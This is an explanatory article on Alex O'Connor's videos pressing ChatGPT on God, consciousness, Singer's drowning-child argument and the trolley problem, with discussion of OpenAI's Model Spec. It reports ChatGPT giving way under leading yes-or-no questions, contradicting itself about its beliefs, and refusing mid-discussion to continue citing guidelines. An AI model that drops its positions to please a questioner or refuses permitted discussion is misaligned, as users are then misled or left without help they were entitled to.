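# Alex O'Connor on what chatbot moral reasoning reveals about AI and about human ethics

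## Alex O'Connor, his view of ethics and his first conversations with ChatGPT

Alex O'Connor is an English YouTuber and podcaster who works mostly on ethics and religion. He began posting videos as a teenager, studied philosophy and theology at St John's College, Oxford, and graduated in 2021, according to Closer To Truth's profile *Alex O'Connor*. The profile puts his YouTube following at two million. He hosts the podcast Within Reason, whose guests have included Richard Dawkins, Sam Harris and Jordan Peterson.

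Since 2023 O'Connor has also made videos in which he questions ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022. He has argued with it about God, whether it is conscious and what people owe to strangers. The videos are entertainment, but they also informally test whether a chatbot has stable moral views and how much pressure it takes to change them. When ChatGPT contradicts itself, it may be repeating a contradiction in the human writing from which it learned its ethics.

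### Emotivism

O'Connor comes to these conversations as an ethical emotivist, which is what he calls himself in *An Introduction to Ethical Emotivism with Simon Blackburn*. He means that sentences like "Murder is wrong" are "expressions of emotional attitudes, and nothing more". He translates that sentence as "Murder! Grr!" and writes approval of charity as the word "Charity" followed by a smiley face.

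According to emotivism, "Murder is wrong" expresses a feeling, as a growl does. A growl can be insincere, but it makes no claim that could be true or false, so philosophers say it is not truth-apt. O'Connor compares moral sentences to commands, since "Go over there at once!" may be rude or pointless but can't be false. Emotivism therefore belongs to non-cognitivism, the family of theories on which moral sentences do something other than state facts. It is easily confused with a milder view, on which "Murder is wrong" means "I disapprove of murder". That second sentence reports a fact about the speaker, and it is false if the speaker secretly doesn't mind murder.

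O'Connor and Blackburn, a philosopher who calls his own position "quasi-realism", both hold a deflationary theory of truth, on which "It's true that the sky is blue" adds nothing to "The sky is blue". Likewise, "It's true that murder is wrong" adds nothing to "Murder is wrong", so an emotivist can apparently use either sentence to express the same disapproval. This leaves ordinary moral talk more or less intact, though critics doubt that expressions of disapproval can serve as premises in an argument.

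An emotivist can still ask for moral consistency, which means giving the same verdict on cases that do not differ in any morally relevant way. Someone who condemns one case but not another just like it should be able to explain why, whether or not either response is true. ChatGPT, however, tells O'Connor that it has no feelings. If both that claim and emotivism are right, its condemnation of murder has the form of an attitude that it does not hold. At most, it echoes the attitudes of the people whose writing it learned from.

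### Where a chatbot's moral answers come from

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write and converse. During training it guesses how a passage continues, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the billions of numbers inside it to make the next guess slightly closer. Developers usually scrape freely available text from the internet, as a philosophy teacher writing for the Prindle Institute complains. That text includes sermons, forum quarrels and ethics lectures, so after this training a model can continue a defence of almost any position. But some judgements are far more common than others. Modern writers almost all condemn slavery but disagree about abortion, and we would expect a model's answers to lean the same way.

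A model trained only to predict text is poor at conversation. It may follow a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Developers therefore add preference training, a later stage that adjusts the model towards answers that people, or other models, rate highly. In a typical version, raters compare two answers to the same message, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers tune the chatbot to score well with that model. Raters tend to like courtesy and balance, and they may also like being told they are right. This matters for anyone testing a chatbot's ethics, because a model can get good ratings through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with its user or give way under pressure, whatever the merits.

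Companies also write rules for how a chatbot should behave, and OpenAI has published its own, the Model Spec, since 2024. Such rules can reach the model as instructions to raters, as training examples based on them, or as text that the model receives before the user's first message. In 2024 O'Connor asked ChatGPT whether he was obliged to spend less on dinner and help people in need. According to GoTranscript's *Exploring Moral Dilemmas and Ethical Thought Experiments*, ChatGPT called this "a profound question" and referred him back to his own values. A rule about staying neutral on contested questions could easily produce such a reply, but so could raters who like tact or internet text written in the same style, so the wording of an answer isn't enough to tell which stage it came from.

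This is why "programmed by its developers" is a poor description. In ordinary programming, somebody writes the instruction that causes the behaviour, but nobody at OpenAI wrote a line that fixes what ChatGPT replies about slavery or dinner. The developers chose the text, the ratings and the rules, and then had to test the model to find out how it would behave. They bear a good deal of responsibility for the result, but they didn't pick the individual answers, and two answers can conflict without anyone having intended either.

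### Arguing ChatGPT into God

In 2023 O'Connor tried to persuade ChatGPT that God exists, a position he did not hold himself. He described himself as "painfully agnostic" in New Humanist's *From atheist YouTuber to praying for divine revelation*. In *Alex O'Connor on God, debating, and his time at Oxford*, he told Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper, that he knew of no conclusive proof that had convinced him, though he finds the arguments powerful when someone puts them together.

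According to The Humanist's *Using the Bible to Explore ChatGPT's Conception of Humanist Ethics*, he tried two arguments. The first, the Kalam cosmological argument, left ChatGPT "not entirely convinced". Linford and Malpass's *Did the Universe Have a Cause?* divides the Kalam into two stages. The first stage is that whatever has a beginning must have a cause, and the universe had a beginning, so the universe had a cause. The second is that this cause must be God, because something that produced space, time and matter has to lie outside all of them. A sceptic can doubt that the universe began, that causation applies to the universe as a whole, or that the cause is anything like a god.

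His second attempt succeeded. He used the modal ontological argument of the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* traces to Plantinga's 1974 book *The Nature of Necessity*. "Modal" means the argument concerns what is possible and what is necessary. Philosophers describe these in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Something is possible if it holds in at least one possible world, and necessary if it holds in all of them. In Plantinga's argument, a being with maximal excellence is all-knowing, all-powerful and morally perfect, and a being with maximal greatness has maximal excellence in every possible world (Piippo, 2010).

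*Modal Ontological Arguments* breaks the reasoning into six steps, which come to this:

1. It is possible that God exists.
2. If God exists, God exists necessarily.
3. So it is possible that God exists necessarily.
4. If it is possible that God exists necessarily, then God does exist necessarily.
5. So God exists necessarily.
6. So God exists.

Step 2 is close to a definition, since a being that did not exist in some world would not be maximally great. Step 4 is standard in the logic Plantinga uses, though it looks suspicious. In that logic, what is necessary is the same in every world. If one world contains a being that exists in every world, then that being exists in every world, including ours.

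The argument therefore depended on ChatGPT granting the first premise, that it is possible that a maximally great being exists. In everyday speech, "it's possible that God exists" means something like "I can't rule it out", and a chatbot trained to be modest and balanced will presumably agree to that at once. In the argument, however, the premise means that some possible world contains a being who exists in every possible world, and anyone who grants this has already granted the conclusion. The same reasoning can also be used to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose it is possible that no maximally great being exists. Then some possible world lacks one, so no being has maximal excellence in every world, so no maximally great being exists in any world. This starting premise sounds just as modest as the first, but the two cannot both be true.

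Plantinga thinks the premise is true and the argument therefore sound, but he concedes that not everyone who understands the premise will accept it, in a passage reproduced in Patheos' *Ontological Argument for God's Existence*. He claims that the argument establishes "not the truth of theism, but its rational acceptability". A chatbot that uses the argument to state flatly that God exists goes beyond what Plantinga claimed it could establish.

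O'Connor changed the model along with the argument, so his results don't show that ChatGPT can resist bad physics but not clever logic. The Humanist reports that he tried the Kalam on what it calls ChatGPT-3 and the modal argument on the newer GPT-4. The second attempt may have succeeded because the argument was more persuasive or because the model was easier to persuade. Crisis Magazine's *ChatGPT and the Return of God* (2025) describes a later exchange in which ChatGPT again ended up affirming God.

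An article in The Humanist describes an attempt to see whether the same thing would work on a moral question, by getting ChatGPT-3.5 to agree that the Christian Bible is unethical. ChatGPT first denied having moral beliefs, but when asked "Is slavery good?" it answered no. The writers then got it to agree that any document advocating slavery is unethical. Next they used a passage of Leviticus that lets Israelites buy slaves from neighbouring nations to get it to agree that the Bible advocates slavery. ChatGPT fell back several times on saying that interpretations differ before it stated the conclusion without qualifiers.

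The writers admit that they cheated a little. Condemning slavery doesn't by itself commit anyone to condemning every document that advocates it, and allowing a practice is not the same as advocating it. ChatGPT didn't object when they ignored the first distinction, and it eventually gave way on the second. They also report that in a separate conversation they failed to get it to say that the Bible is ethical, because it would say what is unethical but not what is ethical. These were only two conversations with a model that is now old, but they suggest that ChatGPT was easier to push in some directions than in others.

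In January 2024 O'Connor appeared on episode 729 of Chris Williamson's podcast, *Modern Wisdom*. According to the show notes, *Are People Becoming Less Moral?*, listeners would learn whether ChatGPT can come to accept God's existence. The notes also include the question of whether, in the age of Wikipedia and ChatGPT, "are we now outsourcing our morality?" That question is the programme's pitch for the episode and should not be attributed to O'Connor. VoiceRank lists thirteen chapter titles for the episode, none of which mentions ChatGPT.

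### Excited and sorry

In a spoken conversation later in 2024, O'Connor tried to make ChatGPT admit to being conscious. The exchange will persuade hardly anyone that it is, and he may not have meant it to. The conversation is interesting for his method, which readers can follow line by line in GoTranscript's *Exploring AI Consciousness and Communication Truth*.

O'Connor began by asking ChatGPT how it felt to talk instead of type, and it replied that it was "pretty exciting". He asked what "exciting" means, then what a feeling is, then whether tables can have emotions. ChatGPT eventually agreed that only conscious beings can feel excitement. He asked whether it ever intentionally lies, and it said no. He then returned to its first answer and said that ChatGPT had either lied about being excited or was conscious and trying to hide it.

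Each of those answers is reasonable by itself. The friendly phrase probably comes partly from preference training, and the firm denial of feelings partly from rules or examples on that subject. If so, O'Connor had found two parts of ChatGPT's training that nobody had reconciled. His dilemma leaves out the obvious third option, that the remark was a pleasantry, which people exchange all day without lying or meaning much. ChatGPT said roughly this, calling the remark "not a lie in the traditional sense" but a way to sound more human. O'Connor responded by asking how people would react to a politician who used the same excuse.

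ChatGPT had said that talking was exciting, and O'Connor paraphrased this as a claim that it was excited. ChatGPT accepted the paraphrase and defended it, but O'Connor's own emotivism offers a better defence. The original remark is arguably closer to "Murder! Grr!" than to a report, and by the emotivist's reasoning an expression of feeling isn't false even if the speaker doesn't have the feeling. O'Connor still has a case for hearing the remark as a report, because ChatGPT was answering a question about how something felt.

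He then did the same with apologies. ChatGPT agreed that a genuine apology involves regret, that it feels no regret, and that it had therefore not been sorry, but a moment later it apologised for the confusion. When O'Connor asked it to define a lie, it gave the usual definition, a false statement made with the intention to deceive. He allowed that it perhaps hadn't intended to deceive him. Then he told it to answer only yes or no and asked whether a person who says something they know to be false is lying, leaving out the intention to deceive. ChatGPT said yes, and three questions later it had agreed that it was a liar.

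O'Connor's one-word rule did much to produce ChatGPT's apparent confession. When he first suggested that it might also be lying about not being conscious, it had room to explain itself and said it was not, adding that it was "programmed to simulate conversation". When he repeated the suggestion and allowed only yes or no, it agreed that it could be lying. This admits very little, since anyone who has ever lied could be lying about anything. Its denials are not much better as evidence, because a model trained in how to describe itself would deny being conscious whether or not it was. O'Connor left the verdict to his audience.

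Partway through the video, O'Connor mentioned his worries about unencrypted Wi-Fi, and ChatGPT suggested Private Internet Access, the video's sponsor, before he had named it. This could be luck or editing, but more likely he had given ChatGPT some instructions beforehand. Such instructions can change a chatbot's later answers on any subject, and viewers can't know what else they included, which affects how much weight these videos can carry.

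## The drowning child and the $200 dinner: the conversation of 2024

O'Connor turned from consciousness to ethics in his 2024 video "Gaslighting ChatGPT With Ethical Dilemmas", which Private Internet Access also sponsored. He plays a husband on his way to an expensive anniversary dinner, and he gets ChatGPT to tell him that he is morally obliged to give the money to charity instead. He borrows a famous philosophical argument without naming its author, and he never says in his own voice that he accepts it.

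### Singer's argument

The argument comes from Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer, an Australian philosopher, wrote the paper in November 1971, when some nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter and richer countries were sending far less than they needed. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in their *Study Guide* to the paper, set out the reasoning in four premises, of which they supply the second and third themselves:

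1. It is very bad when people suffer or die for want of food, shelter or medical care.
2. We can prevent some of this by giving to effective charities the money we would have spent on ourselves.
3. Many of our purchases are morally insignificant, so we could give them up without losing anything that matters much.
4. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.

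It follows that we ought to donate the money instead of making those purchases. None of the premises depends on utilitarianism, the view that we should always produce the most well-being, although Singer is a utilitarian.

The fourth premise is the contentious one, and Singer illustrates it with a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone agrees that a passer-by should wade in to save the child, even though their clothes will get muddy. Singer also defends a stronger principle, that we must give up even things that matter if they matter less than the harm we would prevent, but he thinks the weaker fourth premise is enough for his conclusion.

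Neither principle mentions how far away the victim is or how many other people could help. Singer accepts that distance affects whether we do help, but he sees no reason why it should affect whether we ought to. He asks whether your duty to the child would shrink if other people stood around the pond doing nothing. He also rejects the argument that nobody has to give more than £5 because there would be enough for the refugees if everyone gave that much. The argument would work if everyone did give £5, but they don't, so a larger gift still prevents suffering that would otherwise happen.

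If he is right, giving to famine relief is not supererogatory, the philosophers' word for an act that is good to do but not wrong to leave undone. He allows that some acts may be supererogatory, but thinks people in rich countries are wrong about which ones.

### From the dinner to the pond and back

O'Connor tells ChatGPT that he has used a calculator on the website The Life You Can Save, which shares its name with a later book by Singer. According to the calculator, the $200 he plans to spend on dinner could protect 28 children from malaria for a high-risk season if he gave it to the charity Malaria Consortium. He then presents ChatGPT with the following cases, according to GoTranscript's transcript.

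| Case | What changes | ChatGPT's verdict | Certainty it expresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $200 dinner, or malaria protection for 28 children | Starting point | Perhaps give part of the money; whether he has a duty depends on his values | None |
| A child is drowning in a pond, and a rescue will ruin his $200 shoes | The child is in front of him | Save the child | "Yes, I'm sure" |
| $200 for replacement shoes, or the 28 children | The children are far away again | Find a balance | None |
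| A second child is drowning, with about 20 people nearby | Others could help but won't | Save the child, since nobody else will | "A clear moral imperative" |
| 25 children are drowning on a live video feed; 20 people each have a button that raises one child on a platform | He is far away, acts through a machine and can save only one | Press the button | "Yes, I'm certain" |
| He must pay $10 to have the platform raised | Money replaces the button | Pay | Firm |
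| He doesn't know which child the $10 will save | He can't identify the child | Pay | "Could be seen as obligatory", then firm when pressed |
| The children have malaria to fear, and $10 buys a mosquito net | Disease replaces drowning | Pay | "A compelling moral obligation" |
| A charity worker asks for $10 for a net | A named charity replaces the imaginary scheme | Donate, if he can afford it | "It can be argued", then firm when pressed |
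| The $200 dinner again | The amount | At first possibly just commendable, then a duty | Conditional, then "Yes" |

O'Connor chose most of the later cases in response to something ChatGPT had just said. After the replacement shoes, he asked why it had been certain about the pond but was now so relaxed about malaria. ChatGPT replied that the pond was more immediate and that his help there was more direct. He pointed out that the calculator showed what his money would do and that the children were at risk now. ChatGPT agreed, and said that the decision came down to his values. He asked why it hadn't come down to his values when the child was drowning. ChatGPT never really answers this question, which is probably the best in the video.

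ChatGPT said instead that giving to charity is more complex, partly because many other people might give. So O'Connor imagined another pond, surrounded by people who wouldn't help. ChatGPT then stressed that he was physically present at the pond, so he imagined seeing the children on a screen and being able to save them by pressing a button. Chappell and Meissner use a similar remote button, which the rescuer may have to pay to press, to argue that distance doesn't matter in itself. Once ChatGPT was certain that O'Connor should press his button, it could no longer appeal to his distance from the children or to other people who might help. It had also mentioned long-term effects and personal finances, which a free button couldn't test. O'Connor next made the button cost $10, but he never addressed the long-term effects.

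ChatGPT also supplied the general principle, which O'Connor never stated. When he couldn't tell which child his $10 would save, it referred to preventing harm "without significant sacrifice to yourself", which is close to the fourth premise above. It had apparently started to say the same about the replacement shoes, but O'Connor interrupted it at the word "without" to ask what it thought.

When he returned to the dinner, ChatGPT admitted an "apparent inconsistency" and began to distinguish duties from supererogatory acts. O'Connor cut in to say that the situations were identical apart from the amount. ChatGPT conceded that if they applied the same reasoning consistently, giving the $200 would be an obligation too. He then asked for quick yes-or-no answers, and it agreed to each of these:

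- It had called giving the $10 an obligation.
- Consistency would make giving the $200 an obligation as well.
- It tries always to speak consistently and truthfully.
- So, speaking consistently, it would say that giving the $200 is an obligation.

ChatGPT had already made the important concession before the chain, even though the chain looks like the decisive moment. The chain added ChatGPT's promise to be consistent, which O'Connor used to remove the "if". Even then, ChatGPT kept attaching phrases like "applying consistent moral reasoning" to its verdict, including when he demanded an answer with certainty and it said yes.

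### Whose values?

O'Connor then said that he had told his wife and that she was crying. ChatGPT advised him to balance moral considerations with personal relationships. When he asked whether he had done the right thing, it said that if he believed in the principles they had discussed, acting on them "aligns with your values". He objected that he hadn't expressed any values and had only followed ChatGPT's. It apologised and said it had not meant to impose values on him.

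ChatGPT's next few answers contradict each other more plainly than anything it said about money. It explained that at the pond it had applied a widely accepted principle, and when O'Connor asked whether the principle was true, it said it believed the principle was generally true. He asked whether it therefore had moral values, and it replied that it had no personal moral values or beliefs. But believing that a moral principle is true means having a moral belief. O'Connor's emotivism doesn't remove the contradiction, because on his deflationary view of truth, calling the principle true is just another way of endorsing it. ChatGPT could have said from the start that it was only reporting what most people think. That would have been coherent, but someone standing beside a pond wouldn't take "Yes, I'm certain" to mean that.

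O'Connor then asked whether ChatGPT's verdicts were simply what its programmers had told it to say. ChatGPT said yes, but then described principles "widely recognised in moral philosophy" instead. When he asked again, it said its developers had programmed those principles into it. It was agreeing with a leading question, and its answer is misleading about how developers train chatbots. O'Connor's underlying worry doesn't depend on that answer. He asked what would happen if the programmers were immoral without realising it, and the people who choose a model's training text and ratings could pass their mistakes on to the model, which would state them just as confidently.

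He also suggested that if the verdict about the pond came from programmers, it was not based on ethical reasoning. That conclusion is hasty, because most people get their first moral views from their parents and can still reason with those views later.

Finally, O'Connor asked whether ChatGPT really didn't think it was wrong to let the child drown. It said that it had no personal beliefs but that the consensus in many moral frameworks favoured a rescue. He remarked that it seemed to have lost its confidence. ChatGPT thanked him for pointing this out and again told him to save the child. Its verdict was stable, since it never said that he could let the child drown. But how confident it sounded, and whether it presented the verdict as its own, changed with O'Connor's questions.

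### Does the $200 follow?

ChatGPT never questioned O'Connor's figures. The price is about right, since Giving What We Can's *We should've done it in 1955* puts a season of preventive medicine at $7 a child. But protecting 28 children saves far fewer than 28 lives, because nearly all of them would have survived anyway. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, estimates in *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) that a young child in the areas it funds has a 0.3% to 0.7% chance of dying from malaria each year. For Burkina Faso, it uses a risk of 0.67%, assumes that 70% of that risk falls in the malaria season, and estimates that the medicine cuts malaria deaths in that season by 79%. Multiplying these gives about 0.0037 deaths prevented per child, or 0.1 for 28 children.

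So the $200 buys about a one-in-ten chance of preventing a death. Across all the places it studied, GiveWell estimates that preventing a death costs $2,000 to $7,000, which makes the chance as low as one in 35. GiveWell (2024) elsewhere warns donors about this gap between the cost of a treatment and the cost of saving a life.

The gap matters most at the point where O'Connor replaced drowning with malaria. His imaginary machine saved one child for $10. He then replaced the machine with a mosquito net and kept the price at $10, although a real net only lowers the risk of death. At the $5,000 or so per life that Giving What We Can quotes, the benefit had shrunk by a factor of about 500. ChatGPT said that the underlying principle remained the same. (The nets were a slip in any case. The Life You Can Save's *Malaria Consortium* describes a programme that gives children medicine.)

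This is only a small problem for Singer's argument. Chappell and Meissner say that you should save the child even if it ruins a suit worth several thousand dollars, which is roughly what it costs to save a life through a good charity. They also argue that you should wade in when you aren't sure the child is drowning, as long as the chance of helping is high enough to justify the cost. The bigger problem is for O'Connor's charge of inconsistency. He told ChatGPT that the donation could save "even more lives" than the rescue. At GiveWell's prices, ruining $200 shoes to rescue the child saves ten to 35 times as many lives as giving $200 to charity, so it is consistent to be sure about the rescue and hesitant about the donation.

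He was also wrong to treat the amount as irrelevant, because the weaker principle requires only insignificant sacrifices and $200 is a bigger sacrifice than $10. ChatGPT could not have relied on this alone, because it had already told him to ruin $200 shoes. But it could have questioned his description of the dinner as trivial, since a first anniversary is arguably significant enough that the principle doesn't require giving it up. ChatGPT had called the anniversary a "meaningful milestone" at the start, but it didn't offer this as a reason when O'Connor came back to the $200.

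If a $10 gift is a duty no matter how much you have already given, then so are twenty of them, which make $200, and so is the next $200. Chappell and Meissner compare this to giving up one second of life, which is trivial once but fatal if repeated often enough. They would apply the weaker principle to a person's whole pattern of giving, which leaves room for some dinners but still demands much more than most people give. Singer's stronger principle leaves less room, since it can require people to give until a further gift would hurt them as much as it helped anyone else.

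ChatGPT's early appeal to emergencies was better than it looked, since some philosophers hold that emergencies carry special duties. Chappell and Meissner discuss a version by Sterri and Moen, who treat rescue as informal insurance in which we all agree to help one another in rare and unexpected danger. That would cover the pond, and perhaps the button and the $10 machine, but not malaria, which is a constant danger. Chappell and Meissner object that such a scheme excludes people who can't return the favour, such as infants, and that it gives the wrong reason for saving a child. Still, anyone who held this view would have objected when O'Connor moved from drowning children to children at risk of malaria, and ChatGPT let him continue.

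O'Connor interrupted ChatGPT's other defence, supererogation, after one sentence. Singer discusses the idea at more length. The philosopher J. O. Urmson had suggested that duties exist to forbid behaviour that would make life together intolerable, and a society can survive without helping strangers abroad. Singer replies that this may explain where we draw the line without justifying it. He also answers a worry he finds in Urmson and Henry Sidgwick, that people may ignore a moral code altogether if it is too demanding. He thinks this is unlikely, and adds that it concerns only what we should demand of others, not what we ourselves ought to do. A chatbot giving advice is always making demands of others, so the worry seems to apply more to ChatGPT than to a reader deciding what to do with their own money.

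Suppose, though, that ChatGPT was right to treat the $10 and the $200 alike. It then couldn't consistently call one a duty and not the other, but it could stay consistent by withdrawing what it had said about the $10. O'Connor would presumably have asked how the charity's $10 differed from the machine's and tried to lead it back to the pond, where withdrawing becomes very hard. ChatGPT could have stopped at several points before the pond. His yes-or-no questions never offered it the option of withdrawing, because they began by treating the $10 verdict as settled.

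ChatGPT also didn't have to be equally certain about the pond and the dinner. If someone is 95% sure of each of eight steps in an argument, and the doubts are independent, they should be only about 66% sure that all eight are right. "It can be argued" was a sensible way to describe the conclusion, but O'Connor got ChatGPT to apologise for being less certain about it.

### The video as evidence

At the end, O'Connor told ChatGPT that none of the situations had happened and that he had been interviewing it for his YouTube channel. "Ah, I see", it replied. But just after the case of the replacement shoes, it had recommended "today's sponsor" and recited the refund terms. O'Connor had probably given it instructions beforehand, as in the consciousness video, so its apparent surprise is hard to trust.

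We also can't tell whether ChatGPT treated the drowning child as a philosophy exercise or a real emergency. Singer's pond is very well known, so ChatGPT may have recognised it. It may equally have responded as if a child were really drowning, when any sensible developer would want a chatbot to urge a rescue without hedging. Its certainty could then come from caution about emergencies and have little to do with a moral theory.

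The larger gap is that O'Connor argued in only one direction. He never started from the premise that people may spend their own money as they like and tried to lead ChatGPT to the conclusion that one may keep the $10. If ChatGPT had agreed to that too, we would know that its answers depended more on the questioner than on the argument. A single edited conversation can't settle which mattered more, especially when O'Connor interrupts some of the answers.

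O'Connor doesn't say which model he was talking to. He could have used either of the two earlier voice systems that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes. The first passed speech through three separate models. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model, which McKay identifies as GPT-4o in *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode*. OpenAI began replacing both systems with GPT‑Live in July 2026, so anyone who asks ChatGPT his questions aloud today will probably be testing a different system.

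## The trolley problem and the refusal to take sides: the conversations of 2025

In 2025 O'Connor put the trolley problem to ChatGPT, which at one point tried to stop discussing it. In the dinner conversation it had hedged and backtracked but kept answering. Earlier in 2025, he had led it to conclude that God's existence is a fact.

### The lever and the footbridge

The English philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the problem in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In her example, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer it from one track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. The tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by having an innocent man executed. Few people think the judge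 should do this, even though the numbers are the same.

Foot's explanation was that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few as possible. The judge would have to kill one man to help five others, which would violate the stricter duty.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, gave the problem its name in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976) and found a case that Foot's explanation doesn't fit. The driver has died of shock and a passenger, Frank, can turn the trolley. If Frank does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody. Under Foot's rule, it seems he should leave the trolley alone, yet Thomson thought he was allowed to turn it. The familiar version, with a bystander beside a lever, has the same structure. In Thomson's footbridge case, George can stop the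 trolley only by pushing a very large man into its path. Again one person dies instead of five, but most people who would pull the lever refuse to push the man.

Thomson suggested that Frank acts on the threat, by sending it towards fewer people, while George acts on a person. The older doctrine of double effect instead distinguishes harm that someone intends as a means from harm that they merely foresee. Frank's plan would still work if the man on the side track jumped clear, but George needs his victim's body to stop the trolley.

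Philosophers are still arguing about these distinctions. Weinberg (2026), in *New Series of Philosophical Puzzles*, quotes three cases by Victor Tadros in which a trolley is heading for Archie. In the first, it seems he may jump aside, even though the trolley will then run over Bella. In the second, it seems clearly wrong for him to pull Bella in front of him. In the third, he can save himself only by jumping behind Bella. He does nothing to her, as in the first case, but he survives only because the trolley hits her, as in the second. Thomson changed her mind about the lever. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), she argued that a bystander may not force a stranger to make a sacrifice that the bystander wouldn't make.

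### ChatGPT at the lever

According to a press report from October 2025, O'Connor and ChatGPT talked about the trolley problem for about 40 minutes. ChatGPT said it could not endorse harming an innocent person, but it also recommended pulling the lever. At one point it stopped, citing its guidelines, and O'Connor pressed it to admit that taking no position is itself a choice with consequences.

ChatGPT's statement and its recommendation contradict each other if "harming an innocent person" covers anything that predictably kills one. They are compatible if the phrase means using a person's death as a means, which pulling the lever doesn't do. ChatGPT could therefore have taken a consistent position that is respectable in philosophy, but this would have required distinguishing between kinds of harm, which a flat refusal to endorse harming the innocent doesn't do.

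The word "recommended" also matters, because an act can be permissible without being recommended. In 1976 Thomson argued only that Frank may turn the trolley, which leaves him free not to. Someone who agrees can consistently refuse to tell another person to pull the lever. If ChatGPT's position was that pulling it is merely permissible, its reluctance made sense, but recommending it went further than that position supports.

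### Is taking no position a moral position?

O'Connor's point about neutrality is strongest for the person holding the lever. If they leave it alone because they don't want to get involved, five people die whom they could have saved. Leaving it alone is still a choice, though they can defend it, perhaps by saying that killing is worse than letting die.

ChatGPT was only advising the person at the lever, and an adviser who declines to answer leaves the decision with the person who asked. The refusal leads to more deaths only if that person would have followed good advice and wouldn't have pulled the lever without it. A judge who withdraws from a case because she knows the defendant also makes a choice that may well affect the result, but nobody takes it as her opinion on who should win. Similarly, ChatGPT's refusal can be a choice with consequences, and even a bad choice, without being a judgment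 that the lever should be left alone.

O'Connor's emotivism supports the same conclusion. If moral judgements express attitudes, then disapproving of the lever-puller and approving of someone who stands by are different attitudes. A speaker can have neither, or have one and not express it.

The distinction becomes smaller when there is little time and doing nothing is the default. If someone really had ten seconds at a lever and asked ChatGPT what to do, "I can't take a position" would have much the same effect as advice to leave it alone. O'Connor had 40 minutes and nobody's life was at stake, so the consequences ChatGPT was supposed to own up to existed only in the story.

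A company may also have reasons for reticence that are unrelated to the trolley problem. It can't easily tell a philosophy exercise from a question by someone planning to hurt somebody. It may not want one product to give the same contested answer to hundreds of millions of people. It may also fear bad publicity. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, lists protection from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. These reasons involve values about what a chatbot should do, but a company can act on them without taking a position on what a bystander should do.

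ChatGPT hadn't been neutral, since it recommended pulling the lever in the same conversation in which it cited its guidelines. O'Connor could fairly have asked which guideline allowed it to make that recommendation but not to discuss it.

### What OpenAI's rules allowed

ChatGPT's remark about guidelines is weak evidence of what they contained, since its earlier answers to O'Connor about its programming had followed whatever his questions suggested. The published rules don't obviously support the remark. OpenAI had overhauled the Model Spec in February 2025 and updated it in April and September, so the September version was in force when the press reported the conversation. OpenAI's announcement of the February version encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions, as long as the model didn't promote an agenda.

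One example in the February version is very close to a trolley problem. A user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and wants only a yes or no. Lopatto reports in *The questions ChatGPT shouldn't answer* (The Verge, March 2025) that OpenAI counted "Yes" as the right reply. It counted "No" as wrong, along with a reply that began "That's a complex one" and listed things to consider. So OpenAI wanted its model to take a side on at least one question about doing a small wrong to prevent a catastrophe.

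Another version came out on 27 October, about three weeks after the press report. It contains a sentence O'Connor could have used against ChatGPT: "Refusing to discuss a polarizing topic or event is itself a form of agenda". The stated reason is that silence implicitly endorses the status quo. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* shows that the line was already in the February version, so it wasn't a response to his video.

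However, OpenAI's sentence is about refusing to *discuss* a topic, while O'Connor complained about a refusal to take a position, and the Spec treats these differently. When a user asks whether the model prefers the current or the former president, the approved reply is that it has no personal political beliefs but will gladly discuss both presidents' policies. By that standard, ChatGPT could have set out the arguments about the lever and declined to choose between them, but it should not have cut the discussion short just because the subject was sensitive. This rule is only a "guideline", the weakest kind of instruction in the document, and the context of a conversation can override it.

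Under another rule, the model "should default to inaction" when two of the Spec's highest-level principles conflict. Those principles are mostly prohibitions on what the model itself may do, such as helping to cause a catastrophe or breaking the law. The rule therefore doesn't cover how a human bystander should weigh five deaths against one, though it appears to favour leaving the lever alone in the trolley problem.

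The Spec's rule that the model should not change its stance "solely to agree with the user" also bears on O'Connor's method. In one example, a user argues that the model ought to help write erotica, which OpenAI's policies prohibited. The model decides that the user has made a good case and agrees, and OpenAI marks this as a violation because the user has swayed the model's reading of the policy. A model that follows this rule should resist clever arguments about its own restrictions, but it can still change its position on the trolley problem in response to a better argument. It can be hard for a user to tell whether a chatbot is keeping to a restriction or defending a moral position, particularly when it explains a moral hesitation by mentioning guidelines.

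None of this explains why ChatGPT stopped. OpenAI admits that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the refusal may have been a mistake by the company's own standards. Models also differ in how willing they are to answer. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) found that GPT-3.5 often refused to decide moral dilemmas, while GPT-4 gave plainly utilitarian answers.

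OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that the company does not want to adjudicate morality at a very broad level. This position fits the reply about the presidents better than the "Yes" about nuclear war. OpenAI could reconcile the two replies by saying that some moral questions are easy and others are contested, but someone at the company would then have to decide which questions are easy.

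### The case for not answering at all

Lopatto objects to that decision. Her complaint is the opposite of O'Connor's, since she thinks ChatGPT answers too many ethical questions. When the chatbot Grok suggested that Donald Trump and Elon Musk deserved the death penalty, its developer xAI changed the reply to say that Grok was not allowed to make that choice. Lopatto thinks all chatbots should respond to every ethical question that way.

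Lopatto's main reason is that working through an ethical question changes and reveals people, and a chatbot's answer lets them skip that work. She also worries about lonely teenagers who may believe that an AI is smarter than they are. Finally, she argues that the answers depend too much on the wording. ChatGPT took no side between adopting a dog and getting one from a breeder, but it said emphatically that adopting was better than buying from a puppy mill. This example is weak because a puppy mill is a different and worse kind of business, as Lopatto partly concedes.

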